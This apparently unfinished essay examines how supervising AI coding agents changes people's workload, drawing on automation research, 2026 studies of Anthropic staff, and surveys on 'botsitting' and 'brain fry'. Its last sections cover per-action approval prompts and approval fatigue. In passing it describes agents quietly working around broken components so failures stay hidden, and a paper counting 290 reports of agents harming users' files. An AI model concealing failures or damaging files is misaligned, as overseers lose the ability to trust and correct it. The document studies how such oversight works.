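The fan-out formula counts every minute of a person's attention the same, but an agent that takes over part of a job usually changes what the person does in those minutes. John Lauber, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, summed up what journals and magazines had written about cockpit automation by saying that it "increases, decreases and redistributes workload". CASA (2021), Australia's aviation safety regulator, reprints the remark in a booklet on human factors for pilots. All three can be true because the effect depends on which work the machine takes over and when.

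### What automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the work that automation leaves to people. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

The argument is that designers who see operators as unreliable and inefficient automate as much as they can, which leaves the operator with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. This may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job. In a highly automated plant, the operator's remaining work is to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

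Taking over from automation is harder than running the plant by hand used to be. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong with the process and it needs unusual actions. They should then be more skilled than average, but automation has removed the practice that would build that skill.

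Knowledge fades in the same way, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have this experience. A skilled operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time.

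Suppose the engineer with four coding agents has let them move customer records for a year. When a move fails halfway, the engineer has to repair the database without having done a move recently or followed this one. Unlike a plant operator, whose plant keeps running while they think, the engineer can usually stop the agent and spend an hour reading its log. Reading the log makes up for not having followed the work, but it doesn't restore the lost skill, and it is no use if customers are locked out in the meantime.

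Monitoring an automatic system is harder than it looks. If a company installed the system because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the operator can't check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Having operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously, whereas a coding agent that quietly works around a broken component hides the failure.

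Checking can even take more work than the automation saves. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it. They still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer was an extra job. In another study, by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Automation seems to help most when the person already has a lot to do.

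The most successful automatic systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is out of the question. The engineer could similarly move some records without an agent every month. This would reduce output every month to maintain a skill the engineer may need once a year, so a manager who looks only at output will want to cut the practice sessions.

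### Relief at the wrong time

Automation can also take work away when the person has time to spare and add it when they have none. Woods, Dekker and colleagues credit the aviation researcher Earl Wiener with naming this "clumsy automation" and give the flight management computer as an example. A crew can enter the route before departure, when there is time, and the computer then handles navigation through the quiet hours of the cruise. If a controller assigns a different runway shortly before landing, the crew may have to reprogram the computer while descending, slowing down and watching for other aircraft.

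Wiener (1989) studied crews of the Boeing 757, then a new and highly automated airliner. The pilots were enthusiastic about flying it but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload. Wiener's slides, published by NASA, report that workload may go up or down, and that pilots spend less time looking outside near airports, where traffic is densest. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* extends the concern to operating rooms, nuclear plants and other places where a busy period can already take all of a person's capacity.

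Averages hide this effect. In an invented example, agents cut the engineer's utilisation from 60% to 30% in seven ordinary hours of the day, but raise it from 80% to 95% in the hour before a release, when someone has to check all the agents' work together. Average utilisation for the day falls from about 63% to 38%, but in the hour before the release, when a missed error reaches customers, the engineer has 3 minutes to spare instead of 12.

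### Eighteen experiments

To find out how often the risk Bainbridge and Wiener described occurs, researchers have run experiments that vary how much of a task is automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people ran a simulated control task that involved monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The experimenters varied how the person and the computer divided these steps, and made the automation fail several times.

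Performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen option, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if the computer had been doing this step for them. When the computer selected the option instead, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, but performance was only slightly better. Results were significantly poorer when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. For this task, a designer would therefore automate carrying out the option to increase output, or selecting it to relieve the operator.

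In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect a higher degree of automation (DOA) to improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but to make performance fall further when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. They had tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the one with 30 people.

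The experiments measured very different things, so the meta-analysis used only rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, −1 means that it always went with a lower one, and 0 means no consistent relation. The averages were:

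| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average score | Individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | better in 12, worse in 1 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | worse in 5 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | lower in 6, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | lower in 5, higher in 2 |

The gain in routine performance is the most dependable result, and the reduction in workload is the least. The average reduction was on the border of statistical significance, and half of the experiments in which people reported their workload found none. In eight of the experiments, people also had a second task, which shows how much attention the main one left over. With more automation, they did better on the second task in three of the eight and no differently in the other five.

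Rankings also lose information. In the meta-analysis, the 30-person experiment has a score of +0.80, which means workload rose with the degree of automation, although workload in that experiment was lower when the computer did the selecting. Both can be true, because a single ranking from less to more automation can't show which part of the task made the difference. The scores also don't measure the size of an effect, so a manager can't tell from −0.34 how much longer an outage would last.

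The losses seem to begin when automation helps to choose or carry out an action, rather than only gathering and analysing information. Six of the experiments compared these two kinds of automation. In these six, the average score rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The explanation in the meta-analysis is that people keep track of the situation when they choose their own actions, and lose track when the machine chooses. An engineer who reads an agent's diagnosis of the login fault and decides on the repair would thus be better prepared for a wrong diagnosis than one who receives a repair to approve. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is uncertain. The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation below which the benefits come without losses.

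### Do professionals show the same losses?

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the predictions on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews followed procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computerised help. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. Neither workload nor the crews' performance when something failed changed reliably. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

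Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not really tested the model. A valve in the plant failed, but the computerised procedures kept working, and more help from a working system might well make a faulty valve easier to deal with. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure, and with only eight crews it could easily have missed a real difference. Operators also reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight.

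The objection about the valve is the least convincing for anyone who supervises agents, because many failures begin outside the automation. A coding agent may follow its instructions correctly while working from a corrupted table, and its supervisor still has to notice the problem. The objection about numbers is stronger. Eight crews are too few to show that an effect is absent, and every scenario involved a stuck valve, so the crews can't have been very surprised by the fourth one.

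In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and kept their conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about what laboratory evidence can show. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex technical systems are different in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. On that view, another 18 experiments with students would reveal little about a control room. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces, but note that aviation accident reports often identify the same causes.

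People who are new to a task probably do lose awareness and perform worse after a failure, but it is uncertain whether trained crews do. The two sides' findings on workload are closer than their exchange suggests. The laboratory studies show a weak average reduction and the nuclear crews showed none, so neither result gives a manager good reason to expect a more autonomous system to leave its supervisor with much less to do.

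### Too little to do

Sometimes the person does have less to do and mostly watches. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and were asked to report its rare double jumps. Bainbridge concludes from research of this kind that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That puts it strongly, since Mackworth's watchers missed more jumps as time went on but caught most of them. Still, a supervisor who misses a quarter of the serious errors is a poor safeguard. Bainbridge's solution is to have an automatic alarm do the watching, although someone must then notice when the alarm fails.

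Lack of involvement, rather than automation itself, may cause attention to drift. Gouraud (2017) describes a study by Casner and Schooler of how often pilots' minds wandered in the cockpit. The level of automation made no significant difference, but their minds wandered more when they were not interacting with anything around them and when everything seemed under control. For the engineer, an agent that asks a real question after three hours of work would therefore be less of a problem than one that reports that all is well after the same time.

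Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that people have less attention available when a task demands little of them. The usual explanation of overload assumes instead that the amount is fixed, so a person with little to do should have plenty in reserve and cope well with an emergency. Young and Stanton tested their idea in a driving simulator, where people drove with different amounts of automation and did a second, visual task whenever they could spare the attention. With more automation, drivers had more time to look at the second task but gave fewer correct answers per second of looking. Young and Stanton took this as a sign that less attention was available in total.

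An example with invented numbers shows why this would matter. Suppose an engineer can normally handle 100 units of demand, and a failed database move requires 80. If an afternoon of watching agents has reduced the engineer's capacity to 60, the failure overloads them, though they could have managed it on a busy morning.

Another possible explanation for the simulator result is that relaxed drivers put less effort into an unimportant second task. Drivers who are holding back effort can use it as soon as an alarm sounds, unlike drivers whose capacity has shrunk. The evidence from real and simulated cars also does not settle how common underload is. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. In some studies partly automated driving moved workload away from its best level, and in others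 drivers had about the same workload as when they drove manually.

If underload does harm supervision, the aim needs a lower limit as well as an upper one:

maximise *A*, subject to *L* ≤ *W*(*A*) ≤ *C*

*L* is the smallest workload at which the person still pays attention and could step in. Xu and colleagues' version of the aim has only the upper limit, *C*. If Young and Stanton are right, *C* also depends on what the person has been doing, and drops after a long quiet period.

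Nobody has a reliable value for *L*, and Hart's mixed results with underloaded operators suggest that performance may not fall sharply at any particular point. The kind of work that fills the time also matters. Deliberately increasing the number of computer failures would keep operators alert, but Bainbridge points out that they would then stop trusting the system. Asking the engineer to confirm every small change would raise *W* without improving their understanding of what the agents are doing. Having the engineer choose between two possible repairs might raise *W* and improve that understanding.

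### When the person and the agent depend on each other

People often work on the same job as the agent instead of supervising it from outside, and to do their own part they need to know what it is doing. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of giving the agent more autonomy when people work this way. Trouble with automation is usually blamed on people trusting a machine that makes mistakes. To rule out that explanation, the researchers built an agent that never made any.

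Each of 24 students at Delft University of Technology teamed up with the agent in a simple computer game. Coloured blocks lay in nine rooms, and the team had to deliver them to a drop-off area in a set order. The student and the agent each moved one figure. They could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. Every student played once with each of four versions of the agent:

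| Version | What the student told the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each single step, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block |
| 2 | Combined steps, such as going to a room and entering it |
| 3 | Which colour to find or deliver (the agent chose where to look) |
| 4 | Only to achieve the goal (the agent decided everything else) |

The agent reported only that it had finished what it had been told to do. Version 4 could finish the whole game unaided, so its neglect time was infinite and it was the best agent possible by the fan-out formula.

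As expected, the students gave fewer commands at each higher level of autonomy and found the agent less demanding to manage. But they found it harder to tell what the agent was doing and what it would do next, which Johnson and colleagues call opacity. Both trends were statistically significant.

Teams were fastest on average with version 3 and slower with version 4, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.20), because times varied by about 160 seconds from one game to the next, while a typical mix-up added perhaps 30. The researchers also report that 83% of the students got their best time with a version other than 4, but 75% would be expected to do so even if all four versions were equally good.

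The mistakes are better evidence. With version 4, the student and the agent sometimes wasted effort by carrying blocks of the same colour at once, which hardly ever happened with the other versions. The version 4 agent also blocked the student from entering a room far more often. Students lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them in the wrong order, and the agent lost none. Five of the ten were lost with version 4 and three with version 1. Johnson and colleagues attributed the version 1 losses to the heavy workload and the version 4 losses to opacity.

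This follows from the rules of the game. With version 3, the student decided which colour the agent should look for, and so could safely go after another one. With version 4, the agent chose its own colour and did not tell the student, who had to guess. The agent and the student each made sensible decisions given what they knew, but those decisions depended on choices by the other that they could not see.

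When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students picked version 3 and 17% picked version 4. They also preferred to play with version 3 again, partly because of its low burden, although version 4 needed fewer commands. Johnson and colleagues suspect that giving commands is not the only burden. An obvious candidate is working out what a silent partner is doing, which neither a count of commands nor a log of interaction time would include.

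The results are also evidence against judging a team by how busy its agents are. The agent was idle much less with version 4 than with version 1, but the teams entered about as many rooms, delivered about as many blocks, and finished no sooner. Version 4 would still have scored better on Olsen and Wood's measure of fan-out.

The experiment suggests that when two parties depend on each other's choices, giving one of them more freedom creates a new need for information. It doesn't show that a highly autonomous agent has to be a bad partner. Johnson and colleagues left out communication on purpose, and they did not test a version 4 that announced which block it was going for. One such message would presumably have prevented most of the duplicated work.

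The engineer's agents depend on each other in the same way. If one renames a function throughout the program while another writes tests that call it by its old name, the tests will fail, even though a reviewer would find no error in either agent's work. Unless the agents tell each other about such changes, the engineer has to keep track of them, and that work isn't on any list of requests.

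## What has happened to people's workload where AI agents are widely used?

By 2026, some workplaces had used agents long enough for researchers to see how the work had changed. Their reports tend to mix three effects. Suppose an engineer used to finish ten tasks a week. If agents raise that to fifteen, the engineer has taken on more work. If the engineer still finishes ten but now specifies and checks code instead of writing it, the kind of work has changed. If the engineer can't think clearly by Thursday, the work is causing strain. Each effect can occur without the others, and only strain suggests that the workload may be more than the person can handle.

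### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines how the company's staff work with agents. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, the study used employment records, logs of AI use, counts of output in several jobs, staff surveys, patterns of workplace chat, calendars, interviewers' notes on job candidates, and 17 interviews with employees.

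By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1. These figures exclude agents that run without anyone directing them. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the combined hours of all agents first passed those of employees in March.

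The six-to-one ratio compares agents' hours with employees' working hours, so it does not measure fan-out. The count includes subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its own job. An agent that runs five subagents for an hour could log six hours, while the employee has only one conversation to follow. The count excludes only waits longer than 30 minutes, so some of the counted time may be shorter waits rather than work. The researchers also assumed a 40-hour week for everyone. If staff actually work 60 hours, the ratio is four to one.

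Output rose too. Engineers' code commits per person (batches of changes saved to a shared program) reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Lawyers processed more contracts and sales staff closed more deals. To isolate the effect of agents, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had started using agents at least five times a month with 74 who had not. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they found that engineers added much more code once they had adopted agents than before.

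This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, especially because the company tripled in size within a year. But engineers chose when to start using agents, and some may have done so just as they began a project that needed a lot of new code. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the researchers' caution that "tool adoption is not random" and their warning that more code is not necessarily better code.

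Anthropic sells the agents it studied. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before an expected share listing. Anthropic published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The conclusion that people are now holding back the agents is also good publicity for the agents. Even so, the logs are more reliable than people's memories of how they spent the week, and some of the findings, such as staff feeling overwhelmed by requests, do little to help sales.

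### Who is waiting for whom?

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Part of their evidence is an 80% figure for waiting, which other accounts report in two ways. According to Park, Fortin (2026, *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*) and Quiroz-Gutierrez, agents spend 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. In the summary attached to Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, however, the figure is the share of *delays* that come from waiting for people.

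The 80% figure is almost certainly the share of session time that agents spend waiting for people, rather than the share of delays that people cause. On the first reading, an agent in a 100-minute session works for only 20 minutes. On the second, if the same session has 30 minutes of delays, the agent waits for a person for 24 minutes and works for 70. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's essay on the study, also describes the agents as spending more time waiting for people than working, which would not follow from a share of delays.

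Even on that reading, the figure doesn't show how busy anyone is. In the earlier queueing example, agents run for 20 minutes and then need 5 minutes of attention. An engineer with 20 agents would have no free time, and on average 16 of them (80%) would be stopped. But an engineer's only agent would also be stopped 80% of the time if it ran for 20 minutes and the engineer was in a meeting for the next 80.

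Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, since an idle coding agent costs little compared with an engineer. A company could reduce the 80% by pressing people to answer faster, which would raise their workload, or by having them start fewer agents, which would lower it. A manager should find out what people are doing while the agents wait before treating the waiting as a problem.

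### Could anyone read it all?

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in interactive sessions. They counted the agents' output in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words per minute:

reading time in hours = tokens × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60

An hour of reading therefore covers 20,000 tokens, or 15,000 words. Hochstein gives the results for four departments. The last two columns below are calculated from these results by division.

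| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week | Share that 10 hours of reading would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 2% |

The engineering figure amounts to more than six million words a week. An engineer who read for all 168 hours of the week would get through about 40% of them.

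These assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. Much of what a coding agent writes does not need to be read, such as commands, repeated versions of a file and drafts it later replaces. If a tenth of the text matters, the engineer's 424 hours of reading fall to about 42, which is still more than a working week. If a fiftieth matters, they fall to about eight and a half, which is feasible. But 250 words per minute is a speed for reading ordinary prose. Someone looking for a mistake in unfamiliar code will read far more slowly, and may have to run the code or ask a colleague what it was supposed to do.

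Engineers can't follow a rule that a person must review everything an agent writes. An engineer who reads randomly chosen passages for ten hours a week has roughly a one in forty chance of reading a given passage that contains a serious mistake. To keep the expected harm below the acceptable limit, the company must focus its engineers' reading on the riskiest changes and rely on automatic tests or other checks for the rest. Marketing staff could review everything, but it would take nearly a third of their week.

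The estimate is much weaker evidence of overload. It measures how much text exists, but workload depends on how much of that text a person has to deal with. The head of a large department couldn't read every email the staff send either, but that doesn't mean they are overloaded. An engineer who reads 2% of the agents' output may have a manageable workload and still know very little about what the agents are doing.

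A fall in the quality of the work would be one sign of overload. The researchers compared code that agents had written with code that the same person had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the program, and found no difference in how often people later deleted or reversed it. This is mildly reassuring about the agents, but it can't rule out overload. Tired engineers might write worse code themselves as well as miss errors in the agents' code, and the comparison would still show no difference. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, since people can't reverse those.

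Figures on the checking itself would be more useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how well AI companies oversee their agents' actions and how much of the research AI performs.

### More work taken on

An earlier study by Anthropic (2025) suggests that its engineers mostly used the time agents saved to do more work rather than to go home earlier. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before, and that it made them 50% more productive on average, up from 20%.

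The survey asked about time and output separately for each type of task. For almost every type, people reported spending somewhat less time than they would have without Claude and producing considerably more. For instance, someone might spend a little less time debugging but fix many more bugs.

The engineers also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This included interactive dashboards, extra documentation, exploratory experiments, and fixes for minor annoyances that nobody had found time for. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this additional work would make up about 16% of everything they did, or most of a day each week for a typical engineer.

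That extra work is presumably worth something, and the engineers seem to have chosen much of it themselves. Its effect on workload is harder to judge. Hart's drone operators also filled their quiet periods with activity that the mission didn't need, so extra work doesn't prove that people are under pressure. But every new tool needs maintenance, and an engineer who builds three dashboards because they are now easy to build will have to fix them later.

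Anthropic found that employees' answers about time saved clustered at opposite extremes, and some spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. Their reasons included cleaning up its code and the mental effort of understanding code they had not written. A few gave more positive reasons, such as persisting with problems they would once have abandoned. The people who saved time may have been the ones who gave Claude tasks they could check quickly.

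All of this relies on people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. Anthropic cites METR's finding that experienced developers who worked on code they knew well overestimated how much AI had helped them. The logs are consistent with the general direction of the estimates, since engineers merged 67% more code changes per day when the company adopted its coding agent, Claude Code. But the logs don't record how people used the hours they saved, and Anthropic says it does not know whether they spent them on more engineering, on checking Claude's work or away from work.

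Employees in the 2026 study described more pressure. One spoke of an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that staff take on harder problems as soon as a new model arrives. Unlike most employers, Anthropic was growing very quickly and competing with other AI companies, so its employees might have felt much of this pressure even without agents. But heavy use extends beyond AI companies. Anthropic reports, from an analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, that Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

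### Managing agents instead of doing the task

Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for work on the agents rather than on the task itself. It includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting how to work with them. Employees have even given agents performance reviews. The share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein notes that it was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%.

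The 22% is a share of chats with Claude, although Bot Mutiny describes it as a share of employees' time. According to Park, an automatic classifier read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats and judged whether each chat was about meta-work. An employee who has two short chats about a dashboard and eight long ones about a database would score 20%, however many hours each took, and time away from Claude isn't counted.

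The figure also leaves out much of what a supervisor does. When the engineer answers the database agent's question about two conflicting tables, the chat is still about moving records, so it would probably count as ordinary work. Reading an agent's changes in a separate program produces no chat. The total time spent on supervision could therefore be well above or below 22% of the working day. The rise from 10% to 22% is more informative than the 22% itself, because the same definition presumably applied throughout. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce that rise, even if the researchers had spread the 2,000 summaries over twelve months.

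In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic asked its staff an open question about how AI had changed their daily work, and a fifth of the answers described a shift from doing the work to managing Claude. Calendars show that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's growth explains some of that, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. Some jobs changed completely. For example, a product design team that used to write short pieces of text for the company's website handed that task to AI and moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude.

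Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the interviewees, companies were hiring fewer people but rarely laying anyone off, and AI often helped most where they had reorganised people's roles around it. In *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, Cawley (2026) quotes a description of this approach as moving people towards whatever AI couldn't yet do. Bainbridge had criticised the same approach in industrial plants. Cawley also reports that workers can feel watched when their leaders push AI.

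The interviews show that the change in the kind of work isn't limited to one AI company, but they don't show how common it is. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, most contributed a single interview, and a company that had tried agents and given up would not be included. The interviews also don't measure workload.

Hiring fewer junior staff could increase workload later. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, while managers put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein observes that senior engineers have to start as junior ones. If companies stop training junior engineers, fewer people will have enough experience to check agents' work, while the agents produce more of it. Bainbridge reported the same worry about plant operators.

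Eberly's *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired* reports on a larger survey, in which the Work AI Institute questioned 6,000 full-time office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia in December 2025 and January 2026. Workers said they spent 6.4 hours a week on what the institute calls "botsitting", which IT Brief UK describes as giving AI systems the background they need, supervising results, correcting mistakes, cleaning up what the systems produce and switching between tools. This took up 37% of the time they spent on AI, slightly more than the 36% they spent using it to complete work. If 6.4 hours was 37% of the total, they spent about 17 hours a week on AI.

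The 6.4 hours can include useful work, although the term makes them all sound wasted. Explaining a task properly is part of delegating it, to a person or a machine. The total counts both the ten minutes an engineer usefully spends telling the database agent which tables to leave alone and the hour lost to repairing them afterwards. It therefore shows that the kind of work has changed, but not how much of the change is a burden.

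In the same survey, three-quarters of respondents said that AI made them more productive, and People Matters reports that these people estimated saving about 11 hours a week. The net saving is not necessarily 4.6 hours (11 minus 6.4), because the two averages may cover different groups of people and some respondents may already have deducted the time they spend on supervision. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the survey, suspects that most had not. He says in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* that most people don't realise how long they spend working on the tools to get their savings. According to Newport's *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken*, Rebecca Hinds, who heads the institute, similarly says that people leave out the time they spend waiting for agents and moving between tools.

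Only 13% of workers said that AI had significantly improved their organisation's performance. They might not be able to judge this, and a company can take years to turn individual savings into results. Robinson (2026), in *Brit workers waste nearly six hours a week 'botsitting'*, identifies the institute that published the survey as the research arm of Glean, which sells AI software to businesses and so gains when its customers believe that their current tools need too much looking after.

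### Strain

The best-known evidence of strain is *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. The paper defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity, which is close to a definition of overload. Participants described a buzzing feeling or mental fog, headaches and slower decisions, and some had to get up and leave the computer.

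Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had ever experienced "brain fry", meaning fatigue they blamed on AI. That figure combines people who had one bad afternoon in a year with people who feel this way every day. It also depends on respondents correctly identifying AI as the cause, and many of them might have been just as tired after a day of email. The other 86% of AI users, some of whom presumably relied on it heavily, did not report the experience even once.

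People whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little of it, according to Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*. This fits the laboratory finding that monitoring is demanding work. However, the differences are modest, and oversight may not have caused them. Axios reports that the workers most at risk were early adopters, and a partner at Boston Consulting Group, which ran the study, said that many had a reputation as high performers. Such people often have the most demanding jobs already.

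The survey also found that people felt more productive as they went from one AI tool to three, and less productive beyond three. This doesn't establish a limit of three agents per person, because a single tool can run a dozen agents or none. The decline could equally come from having to learn several programs and copy material between them.

Bedard and colleagues link brain fry to more errors at work and a greater intention to quit. Their survey could count only errors that people noticed and were willing to admit. Boston Consulting Group also advises companies on introducing AI, so it benefits from a problem that better-organised work can solve. The result would be more convincing if another group repeated it, but the symptoms are specific enough to take seriously.

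Anthropic's employees describe something similar. One spoke of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Another compared the job to looking after children, where a child who wants a juice box opened sounds as alarmed as one with a bleeding finger. When all requests seem equally urgent, the engineer has to interrupt other work and read each one to find out whether it can wait. The engineer may lose several minutes of concentration to a request that takes twenty seconds to answer. The study didn't measure fatigue, so we can't tell from it how many employees feel this way.

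Strain doesn't seem to follow the volume of agents' output very closely. ITPro says 26% of people in marketing reported brain fry, compared with 19% in human resources, 18% in software development, 16% in IT and about 9% in management. At Anthropic, an engineer's agents produce about 35 times as much text as those of someone in marketing. The two studies cover different workplaces, and if only 100 of the respondents worked in marketing, the 26% would have a margin of error of almost nine points. Still, if the amount of text caused the strain, software developers should report far more of it than marketers. One possible reason they don't is that developers can test whether code works, while marketers have to read each draft and judge whether it is good.

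## Does approving each action keep the person in control?

Many of the requests competing for a supervisor's attention are requests for permission. With step-by-step approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for the person to allow or refuse it. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. Claude Code worked this way by default for most subscribers until August 2026, asking before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe but says it prevents people from starting a large task and walking away.

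### What it costs to ask at every step

Suppose moving the customer records takes 200 commands, and the engineer needs 15 seconds to read and judge each one. Approving them all takes 50 minutes. If the engineer is doing something else and takes a minute to notice each request, the agent also spends more than three hours waiting. Doubling the number of steps doubles both the approval time and the waiting time, even if every step is harmless, so agents that can handle longer tasks also need more approvals.

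Step-by-step approval also limits fan-out. An agent that asks for approval after every 30 seconds of work has a neglect time of 30 seconds, however capable it is. If each answer takes 15 seconds, the engineer could supervise at most three such agents (30 ÷ 15 + 1) and would have no time for anything else.

Glancing at each command for two seconds is tempting because it cuts the 50 minutes to less than seven. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many similar requests for permission.

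Approval requests are often hard to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents harming files, and 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

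Asking the person to confirm doesn't always make a task take longer. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate steps shortened tasks by about 14% compared with confirming only at the end.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that people approve prompts without reading them, though they may.

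The share of requests that people approve doesn't show how well they catch harmful ones. Two engineers might each get 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. The first reads everything and refuses the 10 harmful requests, along with 60 harmless ones because there is a better way to do the job. The second refuses 70 at random and, on average, stops fewer than one harmful request. Both approve 93%. A third engineer who refused only the 10 harmful requests would approve 99% and be just as safe as the first. The share of harmful requests that people refuse is the useful measure, but calculating it requires knowing which requests were harmful.

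Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate had reached 97% by August 2026. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have been proposing fewer bad commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to the same article, so they do push back when they have something they can judge. But a plan contains more decisions to disagree with than a single command does, so the gap between the 39% and 3% rejection rates doesn't measure inattention either.

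### When one request is dangerous

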